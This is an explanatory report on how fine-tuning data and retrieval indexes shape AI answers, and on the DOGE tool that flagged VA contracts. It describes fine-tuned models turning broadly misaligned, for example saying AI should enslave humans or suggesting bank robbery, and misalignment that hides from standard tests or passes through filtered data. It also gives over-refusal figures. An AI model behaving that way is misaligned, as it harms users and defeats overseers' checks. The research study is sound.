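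Kim and Kim tested which part of a refusal causes this. They fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. A typical safety answer contained a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by an explanation of the danger. They made versions with only the phrase, only the explanation, or both, then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless questions that sounded harmful. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with separate figures for two test sets of harmful requests.

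| Refusals in the training data | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and explanation | 40% | 2% and 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 46% | 3% and 2% |
| Explanation only | 65% | 2% and 6% |
| Explanation that names the request | 75% | 4% and 5% |

Removing the stock phrase let the model answer many more harmless questions. Explanations that named the request, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", worked better than ones that referred to "this kind of behavior". Even moving the stock phrase from the beginning of the answer to the end raised the share of harmless questions answered from 40% to 56%.

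Kim and Kim consider the explanation-only models comparable in safety to models trained on complete refusals, and the two did about equally well on tests that used tricks to get around refusals. But on one set of harmful requests, the share carried out rose from 2% to 6%, which some companies would not accept. The experiment also used models that had not yet been trained as assistants, whereas most companies start with a finished chat model.

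For the call about the former partner, a company could replace "I can't help with that" with "An address is private, so we only give it to the account holder." The new reply would still refuse the request, but it would also teach the model why. Someone would still have to check that the explanation was the real reason and that the policy was a good one, because a clear explanation of a bad policy would teach the model to follow it.

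Another way to reduce unnecessary refusals is to collect harmless questions that the model used to refuse and train it to answer them. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that such training can also make a model carry out more harmful requests, even though both the questions and the answers are harmless. The model learns to answer where it would have refused, and this change can spread to harmful requests. The effect occurred in three models and grew with the share of such examples in the data.

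A filter that looks for harmful text would find little to remove from such a dataset. The researchers created their examples to test the effect, so the effect may be much smaller for a company that corrects a few dozen mistaken refusals. The company still has to decide how many harmful answers it would risk in order to stop turning away legitimate customers. This is a value choice, and an online pharmacy could reasonably decide differently from a bookshop.

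### Wrong advice about one subject

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause misaligned behavior on unrelated topics. This is called emergent misalignment, and it is a different problem from weakened refusals. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks...*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that users hadn't asked for and weren't told about. Afterward, the model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of harmless questions unrelated to programming, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

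The same models usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to accept harmful requests did not show this broad malice. A company that checks only whether its assistant refuses to help with a bank robbery could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

The same code did not produce similar misalignment when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers affects the model's behavior, as well as their content.

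Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the problem also occurs outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

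Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd ones. Subtle errors are also harder to catch when cleaning data, since a reviewer will more easily miss a plausible but wrong dose than advice to never see a doctor.

The OpenAI researchers also varied the share of bad examples in a fixed total of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. These figures aren't safe limits, because a measure of internal activity associated with misalignment had already risen when 5% of the examples were bad, even though the model still passed the behavioral tests.

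Researchers disagree about why bad advice spreads this way. Wang and colleagues believe that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including villains and sarcastic advisers, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters likely to give it. They found patterns of internal activity that fit this account, and changing those patterns increased or reduced misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explaining models as if they were people and looks instead at how closely new questions resemble the training data. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that emergent misalignment caused by training on different subjects depends partly on the same small set of weights.

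The resulting behavior also varies. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight models and 13 datasets, therefore recommends identifying which behaviors changed instead of relying on a single score. For a company, an assistant that gives customers dangerous instructions is a more immediate problem than one that says it wants control.

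### Which models are affected, and can they recover?

Not every model reacts this way. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. But smaller models can also become misaligned when trained on bad advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and all four became misaligned, at rates of 17% to 35%.

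The misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein saw usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early enough would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues are less optimistic about early stopping. They found that misalignment and skill did not separate clearly enough in the model they followed to make it a simple solution. Early stopping would probably do less to protect refusals, which can weaken within the first few hundred examples.

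Good data can also repair a misaligned model, at least by standard tests. The OpenAI team took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and the team reports that 200 examples fully suppressed the problem. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although it is unrelated to code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors declined but did not fully return to their original levels.

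*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick recoveries. The researchers fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair it, and it stayed well-behaved even when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further training on risky advice could make the repaired model misaligned again. A company that adds long, carefully written answers to an archive of short bad ones could misread its results in the same way.

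### When good data hides the problem

In company records, bad answers would normally be mixed with good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested such a mixture in *Conditional misalignment*, using recipes. They generated 3,000 recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 harmless recipes for other dishes. From these they made training sets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

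The models trained on these mixtures gave no misaligned answers to generic questions. The researchers then asked similar questions with a connection to the sea. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. It gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry. Its score on a general test of truthfulness did not fall, so that test did not reveal the problem either.

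The result was stronger with insecure code. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and good chat answers, it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they asked for the answers as a Python text string, which resembles the code in the training data, the rate reached 25%. With 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%.

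This also casts doubt on the quick recoveries. Dubiński and colleagues took models that had been trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 good chat examples. The models could then pass standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when questions contained programming cues. OpenAI's 200 good examples may also have left some misalignment that its test questions didn't detect.

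Bad replies in a company's archive might well cluster like the fish recipes. Suppose one support office gave dangerous instructions for a particular heater while every other office gave sound advice. If the same mechanism applied, the assistant could do well on general questions but fail when someone mentioned the heater. Adding more good replies about other products would improve the average reply but might not fix the ones about the heater.

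### How far this applies to company records

The recipes, the insecure code and the wrong advice were all artificial and deliberately bad, unlike an archive of honest mistakes. According to Vetter and colleagues, language models generated all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also trained models on human-written data, including wrong solutions to mathematics problems, software functions with security flaws, and faulty questions and answers. The ordinary GPT-4o gave misaligned answers mainly when its output was also garbled. When the researchers limited incoherent output, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned, whichever dataset they used. Good human-written data had nearly the same effect as bad data, so the wrong answers were probably not the main cause. The version of GPT-4o trained without refusals became more misaligned than the ordinary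 model, even while its answers remained coherent.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for passages that strongly activated the internal patterns linked to misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. Either the format or the model's wording could be responsible. Support tickets share the question-and-answer format, but people usually write them, so this experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning on them would cause emergent misalignment.

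Training data can cause misaligned answers without being wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that after a model was fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences, 54 of its 918 coherent answers (about 6%) counted as misaligned. Perhaps many kinds of unusual data can disturb a model, or perhaps the standard test also counts answers that are merely odd. In either case, removing every factual error from an archive would not guarantee that none of the model's answers count as misaligned.

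The quarter of operators' claims that T-Tech could not fully support is not comparable to OpenAI's 25% threshold, because many of those claims may have been true, while every bad example in the OpenAI experiment was deliberately wrong. If perceived intent matters as much as Betley and colleagues suspect, an archive from a sales team that routinely misled customers about their right to cancel would be more worrying, but none of these experiments used one.

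Weakened refusals are the more likely problem for most companies. Ordinary, helpful examples, including human-written ones, can cause them even when none of the examples contains bad advice. The effect depends partly on how unfamiliar the answers are to the model. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions from Alpaca and Dolly, training on the model's own answers did far less damage than training on the original ones.

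Having a model rewrite employees' replies before training may help. In the OpenAI experiments, light rewriting by GPT-4o reduced both garbled and misaligned answers. But rewriting does not correct a wrong refund rule, and it can introduce a problem that no one could find by reading the text.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and used the rest to fine-tune a normal model of the same type. About 10% of that model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in comparison models. Fine-tuning on the misaligned model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, even after the researchers filtered out any sign of misalignment.

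The transfer depended on both models starting from the same or a very similar base. A company meets this condition if it fine-tunes a model, uses it to rewrite old replies, and later trains a fresh copy of the same original model on the results. If the first model had become misaligned, the rewritten replies could pass on the misalignment even if each one was polite and correct. The company would have to test the model that did the rewriting, because cleaning its replies more carefully might not help.

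## How do the documents kept in a search index shape the answers?

A bad document in a RAG system's index can spoil an answer as soon as someone asks about its subject. The people who maintain the index therefore determine much of each answer in advance by choosing which sources to include, which version is current, how to split and tag documents, and when to retire them. Most experiments on these choices use invented companies or public text, but two papers from 2026 describe systems that serve real customers.

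### How far models follow a wrong document

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, tested what happens when the documents in an index are wrong. They turned 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects into short reference articles that state the correct answer. A language model then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article, using four kinds of damage at three levels of severity, bringing the index to 182,546 documents.

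A "factual error" replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. A "contradiction" kept the correct answer but added a sentence asserting a different one. The other damage was mistyped numbers and off-topic sentences. Five models each answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, for 52,500 answers. The conditions ranged from no documents to five retrieved documents all damaged in the same way.

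The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the three levels of severity where these apply.

| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Factual errors | Contradictions | Correct and damaged mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 31.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100% | 29.9% | 42.1% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 65.0% | 91.3% |
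| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 51.0% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 89.2% | 95.0% |

With correct documents, the small Llama model did almost as well as the others. When the documents contained factual errors, its accuracy fell to 27.2%, barely better than guessing among four options. All five models did worse with these flawed documents than with no documents, including Opus 4.6, which was the most resistant to the errors. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.6 without documents, but scored 45 points lower than Opus 4.6 with the flawed ones. A company that compares models on a clean index, or on general knowledge, would miss this difference.

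Off-topic sentences lowered the models' scores by less than five points, and mistyped numbers lowered them by between 3.5 and 10 points. But the article with mistyped numbers still named the correct option, so the result may not hold for documents where the number is the answer. In a refund policy, for example, a typo in the number of days would act like a factual error.

In the mixed condition, about 79% of the retrieved passages were damaged, but Opus 4.6 still answered 95% of the questions correctly. Models can partly recover if a correct document is also retrieved. Adding a missing correct document may therefore help as much as finding and removing wrong ones.

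The errors were synthetic, all written by one older model, Claude 3 Haiku. Multiple-choice questions also differ from the open questions that customers ask, and stronger models have come out since. Yang and colleagues point out that the models had probably seen the exam questions in training, so they could sometimes reject a wrong document from memory. No model has memorized a private company's delivery fees, so it has less knowledge to check a wrong price list against. However, few real indexes contain only damaged documents on a subject.

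### Which sources enter

Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, a test based on an invented technology company. Most of the researchers work at Onyx, an AI software company. Language models wrote about 500,000 documents for the invented company, including 285,605 Slack threads, 121,390 emails and only 5,189 wiki pages. The models also wrote 500 questions whose answers the researchers could check.

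Wiki pages made up 1% of the collection but supplied all or part of the answer to 24% of the questions that had known source documents. The 24% figure depends partly on how the researchers generated the questions, but the imbalance between chat and manuals is realistic because employees write far more messages than instructions. Indexing all the chat makes the collection much larger, and the search found a smaller share of the right documents as the test collection grew from 5,000 documents to its full size. Users of an overfilled index might get a colleague's passing remark instead of the manual page that answers their question.

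Leaving chat out also has a drawback, because employees often post a correction there long before anyone updates the manual. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that draws on help articles, learning content and product documentation, all of which the company prepared for readers. This choice favors consistency and makes answers easier to trace to their sources, but a workaround known only to support staff can't reach a customer through the index.

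When no authoritative document covers a question, the LinkedIn assistant can't produce a correct answer, however well the rest of the system works. At best, the user learns that the information isn't in the index. In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recognized that the information was missing for all 20 questions designed to have no answer in the collection. But a customer who gets that response can't tell whether the company has no rule on the subject or someone left the rule out of the index.

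### Which version counts as current

Companies revise their documents but tend to keep the old versions. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives the example of a construction contract. The 2020 original calls for grade 25 concrete in a station, but after amendments in 2022 and 2024 the correct answer is the stronger grade 40. An ordinary search returns all three passages because each matches the question. The similarity score doesn't show that the newest passage overrides the others, so an engineer who asks the assistant could be told to use the weaker concrete.

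Removing near-copies doesn't reliably remove outdated facts, since the software may keep the outdated version. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that contradictory statements were on average more similar to each other than restatements of the same fact were. For example, changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" alters the text less than rewording the sentence does. A similarity threshold strict enough to keep rewordings separate would still merge the old fact with the new one.

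Retrieval software that records how versions of a document relate can be much more accurate. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites an earlier system, VersionRAG, that correctly answered 90% of questions about documents that change over time, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. Someone still has to record which documents replace others, or check the replacements the software infers.

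Sun and colleagues tested the effect of superseded documents by writing near-copies of existing ones with some facts changed, sometimes as a different type of document, such as a chat message that updates a customer record. They asked 20 questions that required the up-to-date fact. GPT-5.4 answered 90% correctly with keyword search, 80% when an AI agent looked through the files, and 60% with embeddings. With only 20 questions, each answer changes the score by five percentage points, so the exact gaps mean little.

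Methods that found more of the relevant documents had higher success rates. Keyword search found 82.5% of them, the agent 72.5% and embeddings 55%. If the search returns only the old document, the model has no sign that the rule has changed, and the user reads an outdated rule stated as fact. Embeddings also did worst over the whole test. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models learn mostly from public text, where a company's project names and abbreviations rarely appear.

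A model can find all the documents and still answer incorrectly. In an example from *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a revised memo corrects a count of interviews from 43 to 34 and adds a new row with the value 23, while an online page still shows 32. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, answered 34 when asked for the value in the new row. In another example, a deadline moved from September 1 to September 2. The model correctly gave September 2 as the current deadline but also gave it as the earlier one. An employee checking whether a report was late under the old deadline would get the wrong date.

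### Settling conflicts before a question arrives

The software can also look for conflicts when someone uploads a document. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) built a system that compares each new passage with similar passages from other files. If a language model judges that two passages conflict, the software holds the new one back. A person then sees both and can keep either one, keep both, or write a replacement.

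To test the check, the researchers made two versions of 100 documents, with false answers in some passages of the revised version. They asked 500 questions, 200 of which concerned an altered passage. The five passages given to the model included an altered one for 85% of those 200 questions without the check and 18% with it.

The effect on the answers was smaller. With the search's original ranking, the model answered 66.5% of the affected questions correctly when the collection contained no revisions. This dropped to 61% when all the revisions were included and rose to 63.5% with the check, a gain that could be due to chance. Without the check, the model repeated the false answer only 3.5% of the time. When the system used an additional ranking model, refusals to answer rose from 32% to 42.5% after the contradictory revisions were added. Users affected by the conflict would mostly have seen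 an assistant that couldn't help them, which would give them little reason to suspect that a second version of the policy existed.

The check missed about a fifth of the conflicting pairs that reached it. The passages in these pairs were typically identical except for one name or number, and the judging model detected the difference but classified it as unimportant. The change from 30 to 60 days in a refund policy is this kind of difference.

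Zahweh and colleagues also simulated the person who resolves the conflicts, a reviewer who always had the right answer. In a company, the reviewer may be whoever happened to upload the file. *ContextNest* (2026) describes software from the company PromptOwl that assigns documents to named "stewards" and gives the assistant only published documents. In the software's stricter mode, nobody can approve their own text. The default mode has no such rule, and a new document becomes available to the assistant as soon as its author saves it.

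The stricter status rules are meant to prevent mistakes like one seen in a 30-question test of ContextNest. An assistant with access to archived versions was asked which error format the company's software interfaces use, and it confidently described the retired format. That assistant answered 28 questions correctly overall, and one using the same search on current documents alone answered 27. The example shows that an archived version can cause a wrong answer, but the test is far too small to show how often.

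### How documents are split and cut off

A current document can still mislead if the model sees only part of it. At AFIR, splitting tickets into chunks often separated a repair script from the problem it solved. Splitting can also separate a rule from its exception. Suppose a warranty covers water damage in its second section and excludes refurbished phones in its ninth. A customer who asks about water damage to a refurbished phone may get a confident but wrong yes, supported by an accurate quotation from the warranty.

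EnterpriseRAG-Bench contains 40 questions that require facts from distant parts of one document. These questions are also meant to catch cases where one section seems to give the answer and another rules it out. GPT-5.4 answered 85% of them correctly with keyword search and 57.5% with embeddings.

*A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) tested ways of splitting documents into chunks on a public set of questions. Letting chunks overlap brought no measurable benefit and required more resources for indexing. Splitting at sentence boundaries worked as well as splitting by meaning until the model received about 5,000 tokens. Quality declined once the model received more than about 2,500 tokens, so retrieving extra chunks to be safe can make answers worse.

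This casts some doubt on OpenAI's default of overlapping chunks. But Bennani used one search method and one small model, and many questions in public test sets ask for a single fact. Overlap may matter more when an exception directly follows a rule. A company can test this by asking questions about exceptions to its own rules.

The number of passages passed to the model is another cutoff. Zahweh and colleagues passed on five, and the passage with the answer was among them for 89% of questions when the results stayed in the search's original order. That fell to 76.8% when a common type of ranking model reordered the results, but rose to 96% when a language model did. In the failed cases, the answer was in the index but the user never saw it. The two ranking methods differed this much even though they had performed equally well on a standard test of web search.

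### Tags and retirement at LinkedIn

LinkedIn's support system tags each document with its product, its language or region, and the date of the "snapshot" it belongs to. The assistant can then limit its search to articles for the user's product and language. If an article has the wrong product tag, customers who need it won't find it, and customers of the other product may receive instructions for buttons they don't have.

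The document tags cover a little over seven languages, while the support service operates in more than 36. Some users probably receive answers drawn from articles in another language, which could leave out rules that apply only in their country.

Tags can help find documents that word matching misses. In the ContextNest test, a keyword search for the definition of a "SEV1" incident returned three documents that didn't contain it. A query for documents tagged "runbook" and "incident" found the right one. But someone had to apply those tags, and whoever wrote the query had to know them. Filing is rarely that tidy, and Sun and colleagues put 8% of their documents in the wrong place to imitate a real company.

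To retire content, LinkedIn indexes its current documents as a new snapshot at each refresh and directs all searches to it. Retired documents no longer appear in answers, but they remain in storage so the team can reproduce an earlier result. Nobody has to remember to delete an old article, but an article that accidentally fails to load during a refresh would also disappear from the assistant's answers.

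When a search index at LinkedIn became polluted, rebuilding it took hours. The team could redirect questions to a collection it knew to be safe, which cut recovery time to minutes.

Always using the latest snapshot is sensible for describing how a website works today but can be wrong for contracts. If a company shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 in June, a customer who bought something in May may still have 60. A system whose index holds only the June policy would deny that customer a valid return, while one whose index holds both policies without dates could promise everyone 60 days. The team has to decide whether the "current" policy is the one in force on the day of the question or the day of the purchase, and this affects which customers get what they were promised.

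Wang and colleagues at LinkedIn report that, in a test based on 100 support interactions, fewer than 0.1% of their assistant's answers contained a made-up claim, compared with 5.3% for a basic RAG system. They counted a claim as made up if the retrieved articles didn't support it. A claim repeated from an outdated article wouldn't count as made up, so the low rate doesn't show that the articles were right.

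In a two-week trial with real users, the share of product and technical conversations that ended without a transfer to a human employee rose from 33.7% to 42.7%. The new version changed the assistant's instructions, search and evaluation together, so the trial can't show how much managing the documents contributed.

### Which user corrections get in

Users notice errors that the maintainers of an index have missed. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (Hazoom, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mosaic AI adds users' corrections to its clients' indexes. The company runs two assistants for business customers, one that answers questions in chat and one that reads support tickets and suggests replies.

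A language model checks whether a piece of feedback contains a reusable factual correction and, if it does, writes a short note. In one example, a user complained that the assistant had been wrong about who can reset passwords, and the model wrote that in version 8.2 only a "Workspace Owner" can reset another user's password. A client's administrator or the person responsible for the subject must approve each note before the assistant can use it, unless the client has chosen to publish notes automatically.

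Among 5,000 pieces of feedback, the model accepted 42.3% from the chat assistant and 21.5% from the ticket assistant. It set aside feedback that was vague, concerned tone or style, or applied to only one conversation. This keeps the index free of notes such as "not helpful", which would be useless as reference material.

The filter also favors users who already know the right answer. When an experienced administrator and a new employee find the same error, the administrator can explain which role may reset a password, but the new employee may only be able to write that the instructions didn't work. If twenty people report that they can't follow an article, something is wrong with it, even if none of them supplies a fact. The filter may also remove complaints about a condescending tone, or about instructions that a screen reader can't handle, because they don't correct a fact.

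In a separate check of 200 pieces of feedback, the filter agreed with human reviewers 96.7% of the time. The reviewers were also looking for reusable facts, so this shows that the filter applies the company's definition well. The company makes a separate value choice when it decides whether to send rejected complaints to someone who can rewrite the article. If it discards them, it would improve its index mainly where its users were already well informed.

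Accepting a correction doesn't guarantee that the assistant will use it. The clients' collections typically contain about 450,000 documents, and the search has to find the new note among them. When Hazoom and colleagues tried real questions similar to the one that had prompted each correction, the search found the plain note only 52.3% of the time. They therefore had a model test each note with several questions and reword it when the search missed it, for up to three rounds. This raised the figure to 77.3%, and for support tickets it rose from 35.1% to 78.2%.

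Users also seem to have liked the improved notes. When Mosaic AI hid them from a random fifth of users for five days, the rate of thumbs-up ratings fell by about 11%, though the drop was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Mosaic AI adds notes and leaves the clients' own documents unchanged. This protects the documents from clumsy edits, but an incorrect article can remain in the index next to its correction. The model has to choose between them, as in the experiments with contradictory documents. The notes can also become outdated. Hazoom and colleagues leave that problem to others, although they point out that a short, separate note is easy to withdraw.

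### Biased answers from a screened collection

Even a collection of accurate, current documents can serve some people better than others. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested whether screening a collection for bias would keep a RAG system's answers fair. They used public data sets and four models, including GPT-4o, and made six versions of each collection, with the share of biased examples ranging from none to all.

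Biased examples making up 20% of a collection were enough to produce biased answers. Screening for the best-known kinds of bias didn't fully prevent bias even in those categories. GPT-4o's answers about race became more biased when the collection contained biased examples about nationality or sexual orientation, even though the examples about race were fair.

Removing all the biased examples didn't always help either. On subjects such as age, gender and social class, the GPT models' answers were more biased with a fully screened collection than with no documents. Hu and colleagues found that the models chose "I don't know" less often when they had documents, and suggest that retrieval made the models more confident. Some of the test questions didn't contain enough information for an answer, so a model that gave one anyway could rely on a stereotype.

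The collection's design may have contributed to this. The fair examples were questions with enough information, paired with their correct answers. They contained no stereotypes, but they included few cases where the right response was to admit uncertainty. A company could create the same imbalance by filling its index with resolved cases and leaving out those where an employee had to ask for more details.

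The models in that study are now old. GPT-5.4's perfect score on the 20 unanswerable questions in EnterpriseRAG-Bench suggests that newer models are better at reporting that a fact is missing. But those questions weren't the kind that elicit stereotypes, so we can't infer from the score whether newer models still have the fairness problem.

The order of the documents also affects the answer. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues studied political and gender bias in four open models in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). They found that an answer's bias is roughly a weighted sum of the documents' biases, where each weight depends on the document's position and the model. This rule correctly predicted the results for new combinations of documents in 17 of 24 settings.

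Suppose the first, second and third documents retrieved for an answer have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first document favors one side (+1) and the other two favor the opposite side (−1 each), the sum is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0, and the answer is balanced. If the first document moves to last place, the sum becomes −0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.6, and the answer leans toward the opposite side. The index contains the same documents in both cases, so counting how many favor each side wouldn't reveal the difference.

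### Who benefits from retrieval

*Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026) tests whether retrieval helps with some subjects more than others. The researchers had two small models write articles from titles, and titles from articles, with and without ten retrieved documents. The material came from a public test collection on cities, geography and military history. They scored each result by its overlap with the real text and compared scores across groups of subjects, such as popular and unpopular ones.

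Retrieval generally raised the average score but often widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. For geography articles written by the model Gemma, the gap between popularity groups grew from 8.3 points without documents to 20.8 with a keyword search. Retrieval sometimes narrowed the gap instead, from 10.8 points to 1.6 in one comparison using military history titles.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each set had only 144 to 245 test questions split among four groups. The researchers also found gaps when they grouped subjects alphabetically, though there is no obvious reason for one alphabetical group to do better than another. The score measures shared wording, so it can't show whether a lower-scoring article was less accurate.

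Such gaps may arise when an index holds many more documents on some subjects than on others. Dehghan and McDonald describe a request for an article on population trends in rural counties, for which the search might return mostly studies of cities because there are more of them. A business with 3,000 articles about its best-selling router and 12 about a discontinued model could have the same problem. Owners of the discontinued model might get fluent instructions for the best-selling one, even as the assistant's average score went up.

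## What do documented failures show about data decisions?

In an experiment, researchers can trace a bad answer to a document because they added the document themselves. When a system fails in real use, outsiders usually see only the answer, and several faults could have produced it.

The most informative cases are those where someone published the rule or setting along with its results. The health-care algorithm that predicted costs is one, since researchers changed the label and measured the difference. The cause of GPT-4o's flattery is less clear, because OpenAI named the changes it made but didn't separate their effects. Sometimes the pattern of errors suggests a particular decision, but nobody has confirmed it. Often only the bad output is on record, so blaming the data is a guess.

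### A script for finding contracts to cancel

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to US veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk, assigned the job to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer. He had nearly 15 years of experience in software but none in health care or government, and no formal training in AI. He started on March 17 and finished the first version of his tool the next day, using AI to write some of the code.

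The news organization ProPublica obtained the code and the contracts the code had flagged, and published its findings that June. Lavingia had also posted the code online, so his instructions to the model are public.

The script gave an OpenAI language model the beginning of a contract and prompted it for details such as the contract number and total value. It then gave the model the same text and prompted it to judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* explains that the instructions ranked contracts by their distance from patients. Bedside nurses were at level 0 and therefore safe. Level 1 included consultants whose work VA staff couldn't take over. Contracts "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care were candidates for cancellation, as were diversity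 programs. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

### What the model read

The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for. That constraint explains only part of the problem, because a script can give a model a long contract in several pieces.

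The cutoff probably worked against the administration's own aims, so it looks like an error even by the standards of the people who wanted the cuts. The model was instructed to flag contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion, without a definition of the term, but it flagged very few for this reason. According to procurement experts, the first few pages of a contract are unlikely to mention such work.

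The model also misread about 1,100 contracts as being worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the script had given the model an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page. Public databases such as USASpending already held the correct amounts. Lavingia acknowledged that extracting the amounts from the contracts had caused errors, and said that VA staff later corrected them.

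### What counted as patient care

Lavingia told the model to spare "direct patient care", but he didn't define "core medical/benefits" or explain what made a consultant necessary, which left both to the model. It flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices. The justification it generated for one was that the service was far removed from clinical care and that VA staff could probably provide it. It also flagged many auditing and compliance contracts as "soft services", in one case after generating a statement that the work was essential for accurate medical records.

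Another contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to reposition patients. The model marked every detail of this contract "not found" but still labeled it munchable, because it had no evidence that the work involved essential medical procedures. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices. The cutoff would explain the mistake if that description came after the first 10,000 characters, but the software might also have failed to extract any usable text.

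Whatever caused the blank fields, the script could have sent those contracts to a person instead of leaving them to the model. How to handle missing information is a value choice because it determines who has to prove their case, and here a blank record counted against the patients and nurses who relied on the lifts.

The model flagged more than 500 contracts because the instructions listed their services as ones that VA staff could easily take over. The VA had a hiring freeze at the time. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that such services are cheaper to buy from contractors, and that moving them in-house could take staff away from patients. Lavingia agreed that some of the work might be better left to contractors. With a better count, the VA could work out the cost, but it would still have to decide how much extra work to ask of its nurses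 and clerks to save money.

### Corrections in one direction

Lavingia's instructions included clarifications based on the tool's earlier mistakes. ProPublica found that all of these clarifications concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought they probably came from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version wasn't "aggressive enough".

Correcting only one kind of mistake can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose a script misses 40 contracts that it should flag and wrongly flags 40 others. Its developer studies only the missed contracts and loosens the rule until the script flags 30 of them, but the looser rule also wrongly flags 30 more contracts. The script now misses 10 contracts and wrongly flags 70. It still makes 80 mistakes, but the developer sees only the drop from 40 missed contracts to 10.

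A company would introduce the same bias if it adjusted its filter every time a useless ticket got through but never read the tickets the filter removed. After a few rounds, the remaining tickets would look very clean.

### Who canceled the contracts?

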